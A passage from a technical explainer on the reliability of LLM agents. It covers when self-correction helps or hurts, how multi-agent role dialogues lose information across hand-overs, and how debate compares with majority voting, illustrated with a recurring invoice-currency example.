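For the invoice agent with *p* = 0.98, a checker that repairs half of all wrong steps helps only if it spoils less than about 1% of the right ones. In 1,000 steps, on average 980 are right and 20 are wrong. The checker repairs 10 of the wrong steps, but if it spoils 1% of the right ones, it breaks about 10 and cancels the benefit.

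Without revision, the agent succeeds at a 20-step task 67% of the time. Revision raises this to 74% when *f* = 0.5% but lowers it to 55% when *f* = 2%, even though the checker still repairs half of the mistakes.

The limit gets stricter as the agent improves, because there are more right steps to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair.

| Per-step success rate | Highest tolerable *f* when *c* = 0.5 |
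|---|---|
| 0.70 | 21% |
| 0.90 | 5.6% |
| 0.95 | 2.6% |
| 0.98 | 1.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.05% |

Revising only the agent's weak steps therefore makes sense. The agent in the earlier example has one weak step, reading the currency (70% correct), and gets 69% of invoices right. A checker with *c* = 0.5 and *f* = 2% raises this to 82% if it reviews only the currency step, but lowers it to 56% if it reviews all 20 steps.

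Repeating the revision does not get around the limit. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, applied the same formula round after round, assuming that *c* and *f* stay constant. In the notation used here, accuracy after *t* rounds is

*p*ₜ = *L* − (1 − *c* − *f*)ᵗ (*L* − *p*₀), where *L* = *c*/(*c* + *f*).

Accuracy approaches *L* whatever its starting value, so revision raises accuracy that starts below *L* and lowers accuracy that starts above it. This is equivalent to the break-even condition. With *c* = 0.5 and *f* = 2%, *L* is about 96%, so an agent with a 98% per-step success rate loses accuracy with every round of revision.

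Yang and colleagues estimated *c* and *f* from a single round and used them to predict five rounds for eight models on eight datasets. The predictions closely matched the measured curves. The models included GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and the only "critique" was asking the question again. The constants could behave differently with newer models or with outside feedback.

### Self-correction without outside information

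In October 2023, researchers began to dispute whether models meet the break-even condition on their own. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the term "intrinsic self-correction" for a model revising its own answer without external feedback. They argued that some of the best-known gains from self-correction had relied on outside information that an agent would not have in actual use.

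In their experiments, a model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again, for up to two rounds. They first followed the earlier studies and stopped as soon as the answer was correct, which requires knowing the correct answer. They then ran the experiments without using the correct answer to decide when to stop. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

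| Model and test | First answer | Stopping when correct | Two rounds unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

All of the gains became losses. Stopping when the answer is correct amounts to setting *f* to zero, because the agent never revises a correct answer.

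Telling a model when its answer is wrong also lets it raise its score by guessing. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that gets one wrong has four left. If it tries up to two of these at random, it will find the right answer half the time. For GPT-3.5, that would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

Huang and colleagues' explanation is that models cannot reliably judge whether their reasoning is correct. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer on GSM8K, it was more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to find problems with its answer may push it towards one of them.

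Huang and colleagues also questioned a Self-Refine result on the task of writing a sentence with 20 to 30 given concepts. The original drafting prompt did not clearly require the model to use all of them, so the critique was supplying a missing instruction. With that prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 53% of the concepts in its first draft and 61% after revision. When Huang and colleagues asked for all the concepts from the start, the first draft covered 82%, and revision reduced this to 75%.

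Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that the losses came from the experimental conditions. A prompt such as "find problems with your answer" implies there are problems. They instead used a neutral prompt asking the model to verify its answer, and set the temperature to zero, which minimises randomness in the choice of each token.

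The neutral prompt raised all four models' average accuracy across six datasets by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. The "find problems" prompt lowered it for three of the four, by as much as 12 points for Llama 3.1. The paper calls the gains statistically significant but gives no error bars.

Temperature cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Huang and colleagues had already run GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 at a temperature of zero, and both lost accuracy. The wording of the prompt explains more. With the mildest of their three prompts for GPT-4 Turbo, which asked it to verify its answer and explain, the model lost only half a percentage point on each of two tests.

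The two papers' findings are therefore closer than their titles suggest. A neutral prompt lowers *f* by making a model less likely to abandon a right answer, for a gain of about one point using three model calls instead of one. Some of that gain may simply come from extra reasoning. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer CommonSenseQA questions without reasoning first and then revise its answers with reasons, its accuracy rose from 75.4% to 75.9%. It also reached 75.9% with a single answer when it reasoned first.

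### Training models to correct themselves

If prompting barely helps, developers can try to train models to correct themselves. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first tried fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on its own two-attempt solutions to competition maths problems, using examples in which a wrong first attempt was followed by a correct second one.

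They counted how many answers each version of the model repaired and spoiled, so it is possible to calculate *c* and *f* from their figures:

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | *c* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| Its own successful repairs | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12% | 35% |
| The same, plus right answers left unchanged | 53.6% | 54.0% | 6% | 4% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
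| The same, plus right answers left unchanged | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

The untrained model changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones, above the break-even limit of about 9%. Fine-tuning lowered *f* in three of the four cases, but *c* hardly rose. In the last case, the model learned never to change its answer.

Kumar and colleagues identify two reasons a model can fail to learn to correct its own work. A model trained on a fixed set of mistakes learns to correct those mistakes rather than the ones it now makes. It can also do well in training by writing the best first attempt it can and leaving it unchanged.

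SCoRe trains a model by reinforcement learning on attempts it generates during training. The first stage rewards a correct second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to what the original model would write, so that the model has to learn to revise. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. On the maths problems, revising lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and raised the trained model's by about 4.4, a difference of 15.6 points. SCoRe needs correct answers during training, but the finished model revises without them.

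Reasoning (or "thinking") models often revise their work partway through a single response. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this by planting errors. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then inserted a mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point or a wrong operation, and the original model continued as if the text were its own.

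On GSM8K, the reasoning model R1 solved 96% of problems normally and 89% after a planted error. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 96% to 43%, and the smallest model fell from 88% to 11%. Because Llama still recovered from some errors, Silver and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning strengthens an ability that models already have. This explanation also fits the finding that thinking models did not self-condition in the running-sum task.

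The planted errors may have been unusually easy to spot. Many contradicted the problem statement, which was still in the context, whereas "12,400.00 USD" does not contradict an invoice that reads "$12,400.00". Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a model's natural mistakes could be harder for it to recognise.

None of these self-correction experiments included a model from 2026. R1 dates from January 2025, and the measured values of *c* and *f* come from even older models, so those values are a poor guide to how often a current agent would repair or spoil a step. The break-even condition does not depend on the model.

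### Feedback from outside the model

External feedback helps because it can raise *c* and lower *f* at the same time. A failed test shows that something is wrong and often where, and when a test passes, the harness can leave the work alone. Huang and colleagues recommend using external feedback wherever it exists, such as from running code, search engines and calculators. The MBPP result shows that this feedback can be wrong when the test that produces it is poor.

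A program could compare the currency the invoice agent recorded at step 4 with the currency of the supplier's earlier invoices, which is information the model's notes lack. The program would seldom flag a correct entry. If checks of this kind led to the repair of 90% of wrong steps and spoiled one in 1,000 correct steps, the agent would complete 94% of its 20-step tasks correctly instead of 67%. A second agent's review would offer the same advantage only if that agent had information the first one lacked.

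External feedback also takes less compute when a program checks each step and the harness calls the model again only if a check fails. The checks take almost no compute, whereas a critique and a revision at every step would raise the invoice agent's model calls from 20 to 60.

### How a wrong lesson persists

Most feedback shows that an attempt failed but not why. In Reflexion, the model has to infer the cause, and the algorithm does not check that inference.

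Suppose the company has the invoice agent rehearse the first 19 steps, and a program rejects the result because the euro amount exceeds the budget for the order. The real cause is the wrong currency at step 4, but the model writes, "The exchange rate was out of date. Request a new rate before converting." On the second attempt, this lesson is in the context from the first step onward. The agent requests the rate twice, but it again converts from US dollars, the wrong currency, and fails.

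The model can see its first lesson when it writes the second, so it may well refine the wrong explanation, for instance by comparing rates from two services. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a recent version of Reflexion that keeps three lessons and replaces the oldest when it adds a new one. In such a memory, the first lesson influences the second, third and fourth attempts, and it is removed only when a fourth lesson is added, whether it was right or wrong.

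Incorrect feedback can also produce a wrong lesson. If the model writes a faulty test that a correct program fails, it has to explain a mistake it did not make. Shinn and colleagues consider this less harmful than a faulty test that an incorrect program passes, because the model may notice the bad test and leave its program unchanged.

In the original Reflexion, the agent uses its lessons only when it retries the same task. If a harness kept them for later tasks, as some systems do with lessons stored as procedures, the agent could repeat the mistake about exchange rates on every foreign invoice.

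### Reflexion with faulty tools

In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) compared Reflexion with plain ReAct when tools fail. The agents ran each of 20 office-style tasks, such as booking flights and handling customer requests, twice under every condition. Gupta reworded the instructions in some runs and injected faults in others, including timeouts, incomplete results and rate-limit errors. Gupta concludes that ReAct is more reliable under stress and that reflection may amplify the effect of faults.

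The differences behind this conclusion are small. The comparison used a single model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. With the original instructions, ReAct succeeded in 97.5% of runs and Reflexion in 96.3%. With heavily reworded instructions, ReAct succeeded in 90.0% and Reflexion in 86.3%. Each percentage is based on 80 runs, half of them without any faults, so the gaps are one run and three runs.

The two agents appear to differ more in how often they recovered from faults. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%), but a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight if the two were equally good. Some of the paper's other figures are hard to reconcile with the experiment's design. For example, it gives ReAct a success rate of 87.5% without faults in two of the four kinds of task, which is impossible with the 30 runs that the design implies.

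Gupta suggests that ReAct recovers better because it simply retries, while Reflexion used more extra tool calls after each fault (1.8 versus 1.2). This is plausible for a timeout, since the error message identifies the problem and the remedy is to call the tool again. The harness can do that without calling the model.

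## Conversation between agents with different roles

In a role dialogue, agents with different jobs talk through a task. One may plan, another may carry out the plan, and a third may review the result. A second agent with different information or a different job may catch a mistake that a model misses in its own work. But each agent learns about the others' work from their messages, so a fact that one agent leaves out may never reach the rest.

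### CAMEL's two agents

*CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) sets up a conversation between two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo. A person supplies a rough idea and two roles. In the paper's main example, the idea is a trading bot for the stock market, and the roles are a stock trader and a Python programmer. A separate model call turns the idea into a more specific task, a bot that follows opinions about a stock on social media and trades on them. No person takes part after that.

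Each agent receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. The stock trader must give one instruction at a time, along with any input the programmer needs, until the task is done. The programmer must reply to each instruction with a specific solution, starting with "Solution:" and ending with "Next request." Both prompts state the task and forbid the agents to swap roles.

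The two agents then prompt each other. If *M*ₜ is the conversation up to round *t*, the trader *U* writes the next instruction *I* and the programmer *A* writes the next solution *S*:

*I*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*M*ₜ)

*S*ₜ₊₁ = *A*(*M*ₜ, *I*ₜ₊₁)

The harness adds both messages to the conversation, and the next round begins. In the trading-bot example, the trader first asks for the necessary software libraries, and the programmer lists five with the commands to install them. The trader then asks for code to import the libraries, connect to Twitter and score the mood of a tweet. The programmer writes code but never runs it, so a faulty command produces no error message.

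The conversation normally ends when the trader writes an agreed end-of-task marker. The harness also stops it if the trader gives no instruction for three rounds, if the programmer starts giving instructions, if either agent reaches the model's token limit, or after 40 messages. The 40-message limit reduces the cost of resending a long conversation.

Li and colleagues recorded four recurring failures:

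- The agents swapped roles, and the programmer began to instruct the trader.
- The programmer repeated an instruction instead of carrying it out.
- The programmer promised to do something and then did not do it.
- The agents thanked each other or said goodbye indefinitely, sometimes even after a message had acknowledged the loop.

Several rules in the prompts are meant to prevent these failures. For example, the fixed opening discourages empty promises, and the end-of-task marker lets the agents end the conversation instead of continuing to say goodbye. Li and colleagues also found that role swaps could begin when the assistant asked a question, so they advise against letting it ask any. This rule has a drawback for an agent that handles invoices, because asking is the obvious response when a dollar sign could mean two currencies.

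The paper compares CAMEL with a single answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 general tasks. People preferred CAMEL's solution in 76.3% of 453 votes and the single answer in 10.4%, and rated the rest as draws. On 100 programming tasks, GPT-4 judged CAMEL's solution better 76% of the time.

These results don't show that the conversation itself helped. GPT-4, a stronger model, condensed each CAMEL conversation into a final solution, while the competing answers came directly from GPT-3.5. CAMEL also used many more model calls per task. A fairer test would have given a single agent the same number of calls and the same help from GPT-4.

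### Fixed stages and structured documents

Three systems released in the summer of 2023 kept the idea of roles but gave developers more control over the conversation.

ChatDev divides software development into stages such as design, coding and testing. Within a stage, two agents talk as instructor and assistant, much as in CAMEL. When the stage ends, ChatDev passes on the result, such as the current code, without most of the conversation. This keeps the context short, but the next pair of agents may lack the reasons for earlier decisions. Unlike CAMEL, ChatDev lets the assistant ask the instructor for missing details before it answers, which makes it less likely to guess.

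MetaGPT replaces most of the chat with documents. An agent in the role of product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a technical design, a project manager divides the design into tasks, and an engineer writes the code. The agents post their documents to a shared pool, and each agent reads the kinds its role requires. The documents have a fixed format, which makes some omissions easy to spot. If the architect does not define how two parts of the program communicate, the design has an empty section, whereas in a free conversation the omission might go unnoticed. The engineer also runs its code and uses any errors to revise it.

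AutoGen is a Microsoft toolkit for building such systems. Developers choose the agents and decide who speaks when, either by fixing the order or by letting a manager agent pick the next speaker. A participant can also be a person, or a program that runs code and reports the output. Developers can use AutoGen to build a free conversation like CAMEL's or a fixed sequence like MetaGPT's, so knowing that a system uses AutoGen is little help in judging its reliability.

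Fixed stages and required documents address many of the problems in CAMEL. An engineer agent must deliver a file to finish its stage, so a thank-you message is not enough. But this structure does not ensure that the documents are correct, as the invoice example shows.

### Three agents and one invoice

Suppose the company divides its 20 steps among three agents called the reader, the matcher and the payer. The reader opens the invoice and records its contents. The matcher compares this record with the purchase order. The payer converts the amount to euros, checks the payment limit and pays. Each agent passes on a short document in a fixed format. A fourth agent reviews a summary from the payer before the payment goes out.

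The reader makes the familiar mistake and records Canadian dollars as US dollars.

| Hand-over | What the next agent receives | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reader to matcher | Supplier number, order number, total of 12,400.00 USD | The plain "$" on the invoice and the address in Vancouver |
| Matcher to payer | "Order matched. Pay 12,400.00 USD." | The fact that the order system stores no currency, so only the numbers matched |
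| Payer to reviewer | "Order matched. Pay €11,160.00. Within limit." | The original amount, the currency and the exchange rate |

The reader agent guessed the currency, but nothing in its record distinguishes the guess from a currency printed on the invoice. The matcher then confirms a match that didn't cover the currency, which makes the entry look more trustworthy. A single agent would have kept the Vancouver address in its context for a while, but with three agents the address is gone after the first hand-over.

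The reviewer cannot catch the mistake either. An invoice that really was for 12,400 US dollars would produce exactly the same summary, so the reviewer has to treat the two cases alike. Suppose it responds to such a summary by switching the currency with probability *g*. It then repairs wrong entries with probability *g* and spoils right ones with the same probability. In the earlier formula for revision, *c* and *f* both equal *g*, and the chance that the currency is right after review is

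*p*′ = *p*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *p*)*g* = *p* − *g*(2*p* − 1).

Accuracy after review is lower than the reader's accuracy, *p*, whenever *p* is above 0.5. If the reader gets the currency right 70% of the time and the reviewer switches 10% of entries, accuracy falls to 66%. Using a better model as the reviewer does not help, because the missing fact is not in the text it reads.

The reviewer needs the invoice itself, or another source such as the supplier's earlier invoices. The company could also add fields to the reader's document for the supplier's country and for how the reader determined the currency. The new fields would solve the problem here, but someone has to predict which facts will matter later.

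*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in practice, in a forecasting case where agents worked in sequence. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence, and the system gave a confident probability anyway.

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) sorted the failures of agents that worked together on puzzles and planning tasks. In 109 cases an agent made a move without confirming the layout, in 78 it gave incomplete information about an object's attributes, and in 64 it stated a wrong count without confirming it. These categories are somewhat subjective. Four expert annotators reached a kappa of only 0.40 on whether the agents had established the facts they relied on, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

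### How teams of agents fail

The best-known study of these failures is by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They analysed trajectories from existing multi-agent systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, and listed 14 ways the systems fail.

The study grew between versions, and later papers quote different numbers from it. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarises an early version, which covered five systems and 150 tasks. A later version covered seven systems and more than 200 traces. The NeurIPS 2025 version has more than 1,600 traces from seven systems, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the exact number as 1,642. The list of failures still comes from a close analysis of 150 traces with human experts, whose agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. A language model then labelled the larger collection.

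The 14 failures fall into three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the shares below, which come from the version with just over 200 traces.

| Group | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design ("specification" in the earlier version) | Ignoring the task description, repeating steps, losing the conversation history | 41.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation, failing to ask for clarification, ignoring another agent's input | 36.9% |
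| Task verification | Checking the result inadequately or not at all | 21.3% |

Most failures in the largest group, such as repeating a step or ignoring instructions, could also occur with a single agent. The study contains only multi-agent systems, so its shares do not measure how many of these tasks a single agent would have completed. It is also hard to use the shares to decide which failures to fix first, because one mistake can involve several groups. In the invoice example, the reader could have prevented the wrong payment by asking for clarification, and the reviewer could have prevented it by checking the result.

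Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix the failures by giving the agents clearer role descriptions and changing how the systems organised the work. These changes helped in some cases but were not enough, and the paper concludes that the failures need more complex solutions. This result is expected if many of the failures come from missing information, because a clearer role description does not restore a missing detail, such as the supplier's address, to the payer's context.

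Other researchers have since adapted the data and the list. *MASIF* (2026) reused 1,048 of the 1,642 traces, excluding those that could not be reproduced or had no verifiable outcome. The exclusion of more than a third of the traces is a reason not to read too much into small differences between the shares.

The list also fits some systems better than others, because it comes mainly from agents that share a workspace and a common process. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looked at agents that each keep a private context, as they might if they belonged to different companies. Repeated steps and lost conversation history have no counterpart among these agents. Ignoring the task description and failing to ask for clarification become more serious, and new problems appear, such as never discovering that another agent has a useful ability.

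### One agent or several

To find out whether a team of agents does better than one agent, researchers have to give both the same tasks and resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The 2026 revision covers six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

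They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately, and the harness joins their outputs together without comparing them.
- Centralised agents report to an orchestrator, an agent that divides the work, monitors progress and combines the results.
- Decentralised agents send messages to one another over several rounds until they agree.
- Hybrid teams have an orchestrator but also allow some messages between the other agents.

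All arrangements had the same tools and the same total limit on model iterations, which a team had to divide among its agents. The paper also says that the total number of tokens was the same, but this is hard to reconcile with its overhead figures, which put the teams' token use at 1.6 times (independent) to 6.2 times (hybrid) that of a single agent.

The table shows average success rates across the models. The paper gives some results only as a percentage change from the single agent, so the values marked "about" are calculated from those.

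| Benchmark | Single | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% | 34.7% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

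On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time, independent agents 35.0% and centralised agents 27.8%. Across all benchmarks and types of team, the average change relative to a single agent was −0.3%.

Teams of agents did best on Finance Agent because the work divides naturally into independent tasks. One agent can read company filings while another looks for news about regulation. A single agent has to do these searches one after another and runs out of capacity to explore each source properly.

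PlanCraft tasks are different, because each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the third job was necessary, since looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its allowance on messages about a three-step task.

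The invoice task is closer to PlanCraft in this respect. The agent cannot convert an amount before reading it, so three agents working on one invoice mostly take turns. A company with 300 invoices could still run many agents in parallel by giving each its own invoices to process from start to finish.

The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, each model attempted only 20 tasks per arrangement. Across all eight models, single and centralised agents differ on SWE-bench by two or three runs out of 160.

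### Two measures of error

The study's most quoted result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised agents 4.4 times. The 17.2 figure cannot be a ratio of failed tasks, because a single agent already fails about half of them.

Kim and colleagues use the name "error amplification" for two measures. The task-level measure divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's. This ratio is typically between 1.1 and 1.3, so teams fail 10% to 30% more often than a single agent. The trace-level measure estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, using the tokens in the trajectories. It is 1.0 for a single agent, 4.4 for centralised teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams and 17.2 for independent ones.

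The paper attributes the trace-level differences to the orchestrator, which can intercept a mistake before it reaches the final result. This is plausible, because the independent agents had nothing that compared or checked their outputs. But when the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, such as overhead, they found no significant relationship between trace-level amplification and success (*p* = 0.66). They suggest that inefficient coordination better explains the differences in success.

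Percentage changes can also mislead, because the same result gives different figures for success and failure. On Finance Agent, the centralised team's success rate was 80.8% higher than the single agent's, a difference of 28 percentage points. The failure rate fell from 65.1% to 36.9%, a reduction of 43%. On PlanCraft, using independent agents reduced the success rate by 70%, while the failure rate rose from 43.2% to 83.0%, an increase of 92%.

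Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This makes sense because there are fewer failures left to prevent, while coordination still adds overhead. The results on PlanCraft and SWE-bench fit the rule, but on WorkBench, decentralised teams improved on a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time. The centralised team's loss on Terminal-Bench does not fit the rule either.

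The exact threshold is also uncertain because it is the ratio of two estimates from a statistical model, and one of them, the basic effect of adding agents, is not distinguishable from zero. The model explains 37% of the variation in success rates on results held back for testing, but it picks out the best arrangement for a task 87% of the time.

### The argument of June 2025

Companies that build agents had reached similar conclusions from experience. In June 2025, two of them published seemingly opposite advice on consecutive days.

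Yan (2025), a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that teams of agents were too fragile for real products. In Yan's example, a main agent has to build a copy of the game Flappy Bird. It asks one subagent for the background and another for the bird. The first misunderstands and builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second builds a bird that moves in the wrong way, and the main agent has to combine the two.

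Sending both subagents the original request does not fully solve this, because earlier messages and tool results may also affect how they should interpret it. Yan's first principle is therefore to share full trajectories between agents instead of individual messages. Two subagents working at the same time still cannot see each other's choices, so they may draw the bird and the background in clashing styles. His second principle is that every action involves implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

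Yan recommended a single agent that works through the task in order. For very long tasks, he suggested using a separate model for compaction, but warned that this is hard to get right. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a later session with Yan, compares passing work between agents to a game of telephone.

Anthropic's account of its multi-agent research system appeared the next day. In that system, a lead agent breaks a question into parts and gives them to subagents, which search in parallel and report back. Anthropic said the system did much better than a single agent on its internal test of research questions. It also reported that agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. The company therefore recommended such systems for valuable tasks that involve a lot of parallel work,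 more information than fits in one context window, or many complex tools.

The two companies disagreed less than their posts suggested, because they had different work in mind. Research subagents that read different websites do not interfere with each other, while coding subagents that write parts of the same program can make incompatible choices. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern, with large gains in financial research and small losses in fixing software bugs. Neither company published enough detail for outsiders to check its claims, and both sell products based on the designs they recommended.

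### What the companies have said since

Cognition has since moved towards using several agents. Yan (2026) writes in *Multi-Agents* that models have become better at using tools and at summarising their context for others. He still advises against having many agents write code in parallel. He reports that the designs that work have several agents contributing ideas while only one makes changes.

One such design pairs Devin with a separate review agent. According to Yan, the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per set of changes Devin submits, and about 58% of these bugs are severe. He does not say how many of the reported bugs are false alarms, so it is unclear from these figures whether the reviews meet the break-even condition.

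Yan found that the reviewer works best when it does not share the coding agent's context. He suggests that a shorter context makes the model more accurate, and that an agent without the original instructions is more likely to question them. This is consistent with the invoice example, where the reviewer had only a summary, because Devin's reviewer reads the changed code itself and can look up anything else it needs in the project. The coding agent then uses what it knows about the user's wishes to decide which of the reported bugs to act on, so the review should spoil fewer correct decisions.

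In another design, a cheaper model does most of the work and asks a stronger one for advice on difficult points. Cognition found that the cheaper model often failed to recognise when it needed help. The company's own model, SWE-1.5, was too weak for this to work well, but Yan reports good results when both models were among the best available. Cognition gives the adviser a copy of the full context. If an important file is missing, the adviser should tell the cheaper model to read it and ask again. In the invoice example, an adviser following this rule would tell the payer to open the invoice instead of guessing the currency.

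Anthropic has begun testing a similar feature that lets its smaller models consult its larger ones. It has also described a project in which many agents built a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The result was about 100,000 lines long. This suggests that agents can write some code in parallel, but Yan argues that projects of this kind have a simple test of success, which most software lacks. A compiler either translates a test program correctly or it doesn't, so the agents get reliable external feedback even if they communicate poorly.

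Cognition also lets a manager agent divide a large job among several copies of Devin. The managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they did not know well, and assumed that the other agents had information only the manager could see. According to Yan, how an agent should report a discovery that affects the others' work is still an open problem. For example, if agents process a company's 300 invoices in parallel, one may learn that a Vancouver supplier bills in Canadian dollars while another is about to pay that supplier in US dollars.

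## Debate and voting among agents that answer the same question

In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. In a vote, they answer separately and the harness keeps the most common answer. Unlike a role dialogue, neither method splits up the work. Every agent reads the original invoice, so no hand-over can lose the supplier's address. But the company pays for the same work several times, and it gains little if all the agents make the same mistake.

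### Debate, round by round

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, ran debates between copies of GPT-3.5:

1. Every agent answers the question separately.
2. The harness copies the other agents' answers, including their reasoning, into each agent's context and asks for an updated answer.
3. The harness repeats the second step for a fixed number of rounds, by which time the agents have usually settled on one answer.

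In one of their examples, two agents had to work out how many gems are in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The answer is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. One agent got this on its first attempt, while the other set up the wrong equation, tried out values for it and got 225. After reading the correct solution, the second agent accepted the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. It agreed on 595 only after another exchange.

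Most of the experiments used three agents and two rounds. The table compares debate with a single answer, a single agent that criticised and revised its answer, and a majority vote among three agents. There was no vote on the biographies or on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Task | One answer | Self-criticism | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
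| School maths (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0% | 68.3% | | 73.8% |
| MMLU | 63.9% | 57.7% | | 71.1% |

These were large gains in 2023, but the comparison with voting gave debate an advantage, because three agents that debate for two rounds make at least six model calls, while three that vote make only three. Each maths test also had only 100 problems, and debate's four-point lead over voting on school maths is about as large as the uncertainty the paper reports for each score.

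### Voting without the debate

A debate that ends in a vote combines several answers with an exchange of views. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured the two separately by comparing five agents' votes before any debate with votes taken after two, three and five rounds of it. They tested two small models on seven benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
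|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Each agent reads all the others, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Each agent reads all the others, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Each agent reads only some of the others, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| A central agent merges the answers, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting alone had the best average for both models. It used five model calls per question, while two rounds of full debate among five agents need 15. The version with a central agent did worse than a single agent.

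Qwen's average depends heavily on one benchmark, arithmetic, where voting got 99% right and two rounds of full debate got 76%. Both methods averaged about 73% on the other six benchmarks. For Llama, voting still led by 2.5 percentage points when arithmetic was excluded. Arithmetic had been one of debate's best results in 2023, so debate's benefit varies with the model and the set-up. Choi and colleagues also tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and again found that voting accounted for most of the gain, but they did not test the leading models of the time in these comparisons.

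### Why talking may not raise accuracy

Voting amplifies a small advantage. If five agents each choose correctly between two answers 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. With more than two options, voting can work even if each agent picks the correct answer less than half the time, as long as each is more likely to pick it than any other answer and there are enough voters.

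Choi and colleagues argue that debate has no such effect. In their mathematical model, an agent gives every possible answer a weight and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. When the agent reads the others' answers, it adds one to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it. Suppose the weights add up to *A*, and the correct answer has a share *p* of them. The agent then reads *N* answers, each correct with probability *p*. On average *pN* of these are correct, so the expected new share is

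(*pA* + *pN*) / (*A* + *N*) = *p*.

A round of debate moves individual agents towards or away from the correct answer but leaves the average unchanged, which makes it a martingale. Debate therefore only breaks even under the earlier condition for revision, because it spoils as many right answers as it corrects wrong ones.

It can also remove the advantage of voting. Five agents that are each right 70% of the time would reach 84% accuracy if they took a majority vote before any discussion. If they instead talk until they all agree, and their average accuracy does not change, the agreed answer is right only 70% of the time, because five identical votes are no more informative than one. This would explain why accuracy in the table falls between the second and fifth rounds.

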